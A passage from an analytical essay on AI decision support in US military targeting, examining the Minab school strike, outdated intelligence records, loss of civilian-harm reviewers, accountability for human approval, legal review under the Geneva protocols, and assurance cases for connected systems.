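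CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If alerts about old data reached senior commanders, it is odd that staff were still waiting for Maven to raise one. The public reports don't make clear whether the alerts appeared in Maven or only in the systems that supplied it. If they appeared only in those systems, commanders could have received the warnings while staff using Maven saw an entry with no warning. This is a guess, but it should be possible to confirm or refute it from the logs.

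### The missing reviewers

After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that their programme, launched in 2022, called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. About 200 people once worked on it. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, and Hegseth's cuts left fewer than 20 staff across several teams. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that a few posts were later refilled.

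No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was because of the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. It is uncertain whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, since the reviewers might have started from the same database.

Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the cuts also stopped the center's work on updating the no-strike lists, which name protected places such as schools and hospitals. He said it was well known that the lists were out of date. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

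### Analysis: what each explanation could have shown

No investigator has published an answer to this question. The following analysis is based on press reports and would change if those reports turned out to be wrong.

Attribution would have pointed to the database record. Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. Changing that one entry from "IRGC facility" to "school" should have reversed the recommendation, while small changes to flight time or choice of weapon would not have. An officer who saw that the whole recommendation depended on a single entry would have had good reason to open that record. But the recommendations for many other fixed targets that day probably also depended on a single entry, so attribution would not have singled out Minab.

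Provenance would have shown the age of the record, and could also have shown how much evidence the later reviews added. Suppose three reviewers confirm that a site is military, and a commander treats each confirmation as evidence that multiplies the odds by 5, for a combined factor of 125. If all three merely reread the original entry, they have added no evidence and the correct factor is 1. A log of what each reviewer opened would reveal this double counting. It is unknown whether this happened at Minab, but repeated revalidation without any correction fits the pattern.

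Neither method would have shown the analyst's 2019 note, because the chain never received it. A log of searches might have shown that nobody queried the analyst's tool, but this would have helped only a reader who knew the tool existed and might contain information about Minab.

The no-strike list has a similar weakness. In effect, a commander may strike a target unless it is on the list, so a missing entry works like a clearance. No public account establishes whether the school was on it. If it was missing, the screen should have given the date as well: "Not on the no-strike list, which was last updated in 2024" is much weaker reassurance than "Not on the no-strike list". (The year is invented.)

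A written summary could easily have made things worse. "IRGC naval facility, revalidated several times" would have matched the database and the review history, and a checker comparing the sentence with its sources would have passed it because the error was in the source.

Warnings need separate treatment because they can fail in different ways, and each has its own remedy.

| Failure | What a complete log would contain | Remedy |
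|---|---|---|
| Nobody connected the information to the target | No alert | Link the tools and match their entries to the same site |
| An alert existed but did not reach the user's screen | An alert in the database and none in Maven | Pass alerts on together with the record |
| Somebody saw the alert and went ahead | The alert, the name of the person, the time and the reason | Change who may override it and what they must check first |

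Going by the press accounts, the 2019 note belongs in the first row and the alerts CNN describes belong in the last. Connecting the databases would not have stopped a commander from overriding an alert, and stricter override rules would not have revealed the note. The middle row would apply if Maven's users never saw the alerts.

Overriding a warning can be reasonable. If much of the data was ten years old, a warning about age must have applied to many targets, and the commanders could not have told from it which one was a school. A warning that "a wall and a second entrance have appeared since this entry" would have been far more useful, because it is specific to the site and somebody can check it in minutes.

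Skipping the checks may also have saved little time. The earlier example allowed ten minutes for a proper check, enough to compare two images and search a map. At that rate, a team of 20 could check 1,000 targets in 8 hours and 20 minutes. Some sites would need much longer, and some staff would have had other duties. Still, it seems a small team could have done a basic check of the first day's targets in days at most, and the US had been listing the campaign's target sites for decades.

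### The checks added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg. The new functions also flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

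This is a single anonymous account of the vendor's own work, and "some anomalies" could mean 5 caught out of 6 or 5 out of 500. No one has said publicly which databases the new functions read. If they only re-examine what Maven already holds, they might detect an old record or an image that does not fit its label, but they would still miss a note in an unconnected tool. Some targeting experts hope for automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would add evidence from outside the military's databases.

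It is also unclear how much the designers knew about the failure they were trying to prevent. CNN's sources said Central Command had allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned from interviews. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the standard damage assessment, in which DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official said the investigation was meant to replace that stage.

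The first useful evidence would come from a replay, in which testers give the new functions the Minab record as it stood on 27 February and see whether they flag it, first without the 2019 note and then with it. The functions would need to pass, but a pass would not be very impressive, because everyone building the software knows this case.

A harder test would use other sites whose purpose has changed, mixed in with valid targets and unknown to the developers. Evidence of the change should sometimes be in the record itself and sometimes in a newer image or a separate tool. Catching all of 300 such sites would be good evidence that the software misses fewer than about 1% of similar cases.

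False alarms also matter. Suppose 10 targets on a list of 1,000 have an outdated classification, and the software catches 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, reviewers get about 59 flags, which take just under ten hours to check at ten minutes each. If it wrongly flags half of the 990, reviewers get 504 flags, which take 84 hours to check, and commanders in a hurry have the same reason to override the flags as before.

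Testers should then measure the software and its users together. Suppose reviewers working alone catch half of all outdated records. If the software catches 40%, the reviewers might rely on it and catch only 10% of the rest. Then 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of outdated records would get through, compared with 50% before. Such reliance is a realistic worry because staff reportedly expected Maven to find outdated records even before it had these functions.

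Kaine's letter asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. One of the simplest tests, which needs no AI, is for an inspector to enter a concern about a test site in each intelligence tool, then see whether it appears beside that site in Maven and whether anyone has to answer it before approving a strike. For real targets, the Pentagon could tell Congress how many concerns analysts reported, how many of them commanders overrode, and what later evidence showed about those sites.

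## Who must be able to account for a recommendation

A rule requiring someone to answer an analyst's concern before a strike will work only if everyone knows who that person is. Dozens of people may have contributed to one recommendation, and after a mistake most of them can truthfully say that their part worked as intended.

Responsibility is a duty to do a task properly. Accountability is the further duty to explain afterwards how one did it, and to face the consequences. In a chain of components, people can be responsible for the decision, the data, a single component, or making the components work together (integration).

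| Responsibility | In the ship example | Must be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Duty officer | Why the aircraft went to Ship A, and what the officer checked first |
| Data | Database office | Who changed the entry to "naval vessel", and on what evidence |
| Component | Supplier of the image classifier | What "military" means in its output, and how often a score of 0.80 is right |
| Integration | Whoever connected the components | Why the fusion step counted one photograph twice |

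Integration is the easiest of these responsibilities to leave unassigned, because an error can arise between two components even when each supplier has met its own specification. After Minab, Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data. That may be correct, but somebody still had to make sure that the data were fit for the way Maven used them.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, says that Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander share the duty to verify a target, even though the DIA supplies the data. Targets may go unchecked if each person expects the others to check. If three reviewers each independently opened the original evidence in half of all cases, nobody would open it in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of cases. One person with sole responsibility who opened it in 95% of cases would miss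 only 5%.

### The argument from final approval

The usual assurance about military AI is that a person makes the final decision. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Many people conclude that somebody is therefore accountable, but that conclusion needs several premises:

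1. A person gave final approval.
2. That person knew enough to judge the recommendation.
3. That person had time to judge it.
4. That person could have refused.
5. Anyone who approves a recommendation under those conditions is accountable for it.

A record that somebody clicked "approve" establishes only the first. The Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports her testimony that the person who decides often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* page lists three witnesses from advocacy or policy groups,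 one from a think tank and one from a university. None came from the Pentagon or a supplier, so the replies to these objections have to come from elsewhere.

Commanders have always approved plans they could not have drawn up themselves. But conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who act as checks on each other, says Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He considers it almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision.

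Clark is right that a human staff differs from software in a way that matters here, although "black box" is too sweeping for a chain that includes a simple ranking formula and a good log. A commander can ask a staff officer how they know that a building is a barracks, and the officer can answer or go and find out. The second premise should therefore require that the person approving a recommendation can ask where it came from and get a faithful answer before deciding. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that small changes in the inputs of statistical systems can produce very different outputs, and that it can be hard to reconstruct a recommendation afterwards. If so, experience with many similar recommendations is a poor substitute for being able to ask about the current one.

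Anyone who must account for a recommendation needs time to judge it. Mysyshyn cited Ukraine, where AI has cut some decisions from hours to minutes. The Pentagon presents the same effect as a success. Stanley, its AI chief, told Congress that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. One reply is that software mostly saves the time people used to spend gathering data, which they can now spend on judgment. That is possible, but it depends on whether commanders use the saved time to check each target more carefully or to approve more targets.

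Carefully checking 5,000 recommendations a day, at ten minutes each, would take 833 hours, or about 70 people working 12-hour days. That is more than the 20 people usually said to run such a cell but far fewer than the 2,000 who did the job in Iraq in 2003, so a shortage of reviewing time at this scale is largely the result of staffing decisions.

**Being able to refuse.** The approving officer normally has the authority to refuse. If commanders bypassed alerts before the Minab strike, as CNN's sources say, they could evidently overrule software. But refusing may be harder than approving. A September 2026 memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shows how this can happen in another kind of decision, the fielding of counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that any rejected request must come with a signed explanation and go to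 a joint task force, and that commanders must also weigh the risk of delay. A similar rule for targets would make approval the easier choice, especially for officers already prone to automation bias. Requiring a reason for approvals as well, such as the name of the source the officer opened, would correct this imbalance.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the commission that AI can make it difficult to determine whether meaningful human judgment took place before a strike. A log could partly resolve this. Suppose it recorded that an officer approved 200 targets in a shift, spent a median of 40 seconds on each and opened the sources for six. That would be strong evidence against the second and third premises for most of the 200. It would not prove the premises for the six whose sources the officer opened, because a person can open a file without reading it.

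An officer who knew enough, had time and could refuse is accountable for the decision, but not for a clerk's false entry that no reasonable check would have exposed. If the officer had 72 seconds per target, much of the responsibility moves to whoever set that pace. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact, for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

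In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo for a Washington think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable individual for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. They also want people to review each of those targets carefully at every stage of the targeting process. The two proposals belong together because a person held accountable without a careful review would be in the position Elish describes.

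The Pentagon may be moving away from having people initiate actions. In April 2026 it approved a revised targeting doctrine, which it has not published. According to NDTV, the doctrine describes people as initiating actions at present, but envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person who only monitored such a system would not approve its actions, so accountability would have to depend on what that person could see and stop.

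### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian, but it does not give anyone a right to an explanation. The verification requirement is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined that treaty, but Just Security treats the provision as binding custom.

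What is feasible depends on time, resources and the situation. Just Security argues that the standard requires at least reasonably current data, and that it is hard to reconcile with a strike on a fixed site based on years-old information when ordinary satellite images showed that the building had changed. A good explanation can also make more checks feasible. A staff with 1,000 targets and no indication of which have weak evidence may be unable to order new images of them all. If the screen shows that 40 depend on a single old entry, ordering new images of those 40 is a much smaller task.

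Lawyers differ over how to judge a mistake about whether a target was lawful. Some treat the duty as objective, so a school is not a lawful target whatever anyone believed. US practice adds a good-faith rule, under which commanders meet the obligation if they reasonably believed the target was lawful, given the information available. Military lawyers often call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried at Nuremberg. The rule is sensible because nobody can act on facts they could not have known. Applied carelessly to decision support, however, it would favor displays that hide their sources, because an officer who sees no doubt can more easily act in good faith. To prevent this, the test of reasonableness has to cover what the officer should have asked.

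The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets this body of law, has long held that legal obligations fall on people and that software should support their judgment, not replace it. Just Security reaches a similar conclusion about Minab, that nobody can delegate responsibility for verification to an algorithm. It also notes that a military lawyer who reviewed the strike using the DIA's outdated classification would not have found the error. Legal advisers therefore need the provenance record as much as the commander does.

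Criminal law only partly determines who is responsible. A war crime generally requires intent and knowledge, and an outdated database entry does not establish either. According to Just Security, a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law is more realistic, because negligence is enough. But prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a specific person, and the offence covers only members of the armed forces, not an engineer at a supplier who connected two components badly.

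### Whether decision support needs a legal review

Article 36 of the same protocol requires its member states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. It is disputed whether software that only gives advice falls under either.

On the narrow view, a weapon is something that injures people or damages property, and a ranked list does neither. Hegseth's counter-drone memo applies this view by exempting non-weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review. The memo covers only counter-drone equipment, so it does not settle the matter for Maven.

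The broader view starts from the phrase "means or method". The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews covers how forces intend to use a weapon as well as the weapon itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make legal review of decision support mandatory on this basis. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that militaries are bringing AI into decisions about which targets to choose, what force to use and how much civilian harm is likely. The law regulates all three directly, so it would be odd to review a missile but not the software that proposed its target.

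The broader view seems right for systems that recommend targets, but it creates a practical problem. A review takes place before a system enters service, while Maven's teams connected new data sources within 24 hours and replaced its language model within months. Reviewing only one component would also miss most of what matters. For example, a lawyer who examined only the ship-ranking formula would find nothing to object to. The review has to cover the connected system at the speed people will use it, and state which changes require another review.

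### What the rules cover

The most relevant US commitment is the "traceable" principle, one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. It requires that relevant staff understand the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation be transparent and auditable. The principle concerns how developers build a system more than how the system reached a particular recommendation. Even if a supplier documented every training set, an officer might still be unable to find out who changed Ship A's record.

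| Rule | Key words | Covers software that only advises? | Single models or the connected system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles, 2020 | "traceable" | Yes | "AI capabilities", which could mean either |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No | The whole weapon system |
| US AI strategy, January 2026 | "AI-first" | Yes | Whole workflows |
| US presidential memorandum, June 2026 | "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" | Yes | Mostly systems |
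| NATO principles, 2021 | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Yes | "AI applications", which could mean either |
| UK's JSP 936, 2024 | "dependable" AI | Yes | Mostly systems |

Directive 3000.09 is the main Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover systems that analyse intelligence or recommend targets. The directive could therefore apply to an image classifier in a missile but not to the same classifier in Maven.

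The January strategy focuses mainly on speed and calls for redesigning military workflows around current AI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Hegseth also ordered the department that month to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang takes this to imply that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints, which makes the status of the 2020 principles less certain.

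In June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI. It requires testing, and its definition of AI technology includes data pipelines and applications as well as models, so it can also cover the connections between components. It defines reliability and controllability, but not explainability or traceability. Its section on accountability mostly concerns free speech, ideological bias and surveillance of Americans.

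The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. News coverage up to December does not report a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest publicly known version.

NATO's 2021 principles pair explainability with traceability, but they are political commitments and leave each member to decide how to meet them. The UK's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, goes further towards assigning duties by requiring defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The policy behind it also calls for designers to build in ways for the relevant people to understand a system's outputs. None of these texts clearly requires anyone to trace one recommendation through several suppliers' components.

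The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence act would extend the Pentagon's guidelines to AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Clark calls this a "big change". The Senate committee's draft would require relevant systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. Both were committee drafts in June 2026, and Liang described final passage of the Senate provisions as uncertain.

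A record of "logic" would differ by component. For the ranking model, it is one line of arithmetic. Nobody can faithfully write down a language model's logic, so its record would have to contain the inputs, the version and anything else needed to run the model again. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to preserve the model's written reasoning. That may give investigators leads, but it should not count as the record of the logic because it often leaves out what drove the answer.

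Rules also need someone to enforce them. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that the systems work under realistic conditions, yet this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's programme to reduce civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Klasing told the commission that, as a result, the military has little ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting.

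### The assurance case

An assurance case is a way to make somebody defend the whole system. It is a structured argument, with evidence for every step, that a system has a certain property under stated conditions. The people who write it start with one claim about the whole system and divide it into claims about components and interfaces, where one component passes something to another, until each claim is small enough to test. British industry and the armed forces have long used such arguments for safety and call them "safety cases".

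For the ship example, the top claim might be that in daylight, on this coast and with its usual traffic, fewer than 5% of recommendations send the aircraft to the wrong ship. The claims below it include the following.

| Claim | About | Evidence | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scores are calibrated for ships on this coast | Component | Test on local photographs, including rare types of vessel | Supplier |
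| Every database entry has a source and a date of observation | Component | Inspection of a random sample | Database office |
| "Military" means "operated by a navy today" in every output that fusion uses | Interface | Written definitions, and trials with former naval ships | Integrator |
| Fusion counts reports from one source only once | Interface | Trials with planted copies | Integrator |
| The photograph and the track belong to the same ship | Interface | Trials in which two ships cross paths | Integrator |
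| The summary names the factor that decided the order | Interface | Comparison of the text with reruns | Integrator |
| Officers reject most planted errors in the time they have | System and users | Exercises | Headquarters |

More than half of these claims are about something other than a single component. A buyer who asked each supplier for its test results would collect evidence only for the top row and perhaps the second. The headquarters also has to appoint an integrator, since otherwise no one would be responsible for the claims in four of the rows.

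Even if every claim in the table were true, the top claim might not follow, because the table could be missing something. So the headquarters also has to test the whole system. If 59 independent and realistic trials produce no wrong recommendation, the headquarters can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%.

Assurance cases can fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was riddled with errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. It is better to pay somebody outside the project to look for reasons each claim might be false.

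### Secrets and updates

A supplier's secrecy leaves gaps in only some rows. If the supplier of the image classifier will not reveal its training photographs, the headquarters can still test the classifier's calibration on its own photographs. But it cannot tell whether a second classifier was trained on the same ones, which matters if the fusion step treats the two classifiers as independent.

The headquarters can narrow this gap by testing both classifiers on the same 1,000 ships. If each is wrong on 50, independent errors should coincide on only two or three ships, so a much larger overlap suggests a shared weakness. This test doesn't require access to secret information, but it can reveal shared weaknesses only for the kinds of ship it includes. For other kinds, an inspector whom both sides trust could examine the training data without sharing it with the buyer.

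An update causes a different kind of gap, because the evidence describes a system that no longer exists. When version 2.4 of the image classifier replaces version 2.3, the calibration test immediately no longer applies, and neither do the 59 trials of the whole system or any evidence about fusion that relied on the old scores.

The June memorandum requires the government to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The headquarters then at least learns that something has changed. But a change can be approved without being tested, and it can be hard to tell in advance which changes are material. In the ship example, moving the fused probability from 0.79 to 0.81 reversed the recommendation.

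Hegseth's counter-drone memo raises the same difficulty. It forbids the services to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. It also requires them to use existing test results and documentation for components that another part of the department has cleared. This avoids pointless repetition, but in an assurance case, reused evidence supports only the claim about the component. Claims about its interfaces need new evidence wherever the component connects to something else.

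Testing every update from scratch would be slow, so a headquarters could first rerun old cases. Suppose it has stored 2,000 past recommendations with their inputs, and the new version changes the order of the ships in 30 of them. Experts can examine those 30 in a day. This method quickly shows what the update changed, but it will not find mistakes that both versions make.

Accounting for a recommendation also requires knowing which model version produced it. New Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September order development teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The record is meant to provide traceability, but the requirement concerns AI that helps to write the code. A similar record for the models that produce recommendations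 would show which claims in an assurance case an update has undermined.

The US Army has already encountered the gap between components and the whole in its Next Generation Command and Control prototype. The prototype combines software from a group of companies led by the defence firm Anduril and including Palantir. In an internal memo in September 2025, which Reuters reported the following month, an Army technology official warned that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Anduril said the memo was an outdated snapshot of the programme, and the Army said it was dealing with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

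All of these replies could be true, but Palantir's reply was about one component, while the memo's main complaints were about the connected system. If the Army could not see what users were doing, it could not have shown who approved a recommendation or what that person had looked at before approving it.
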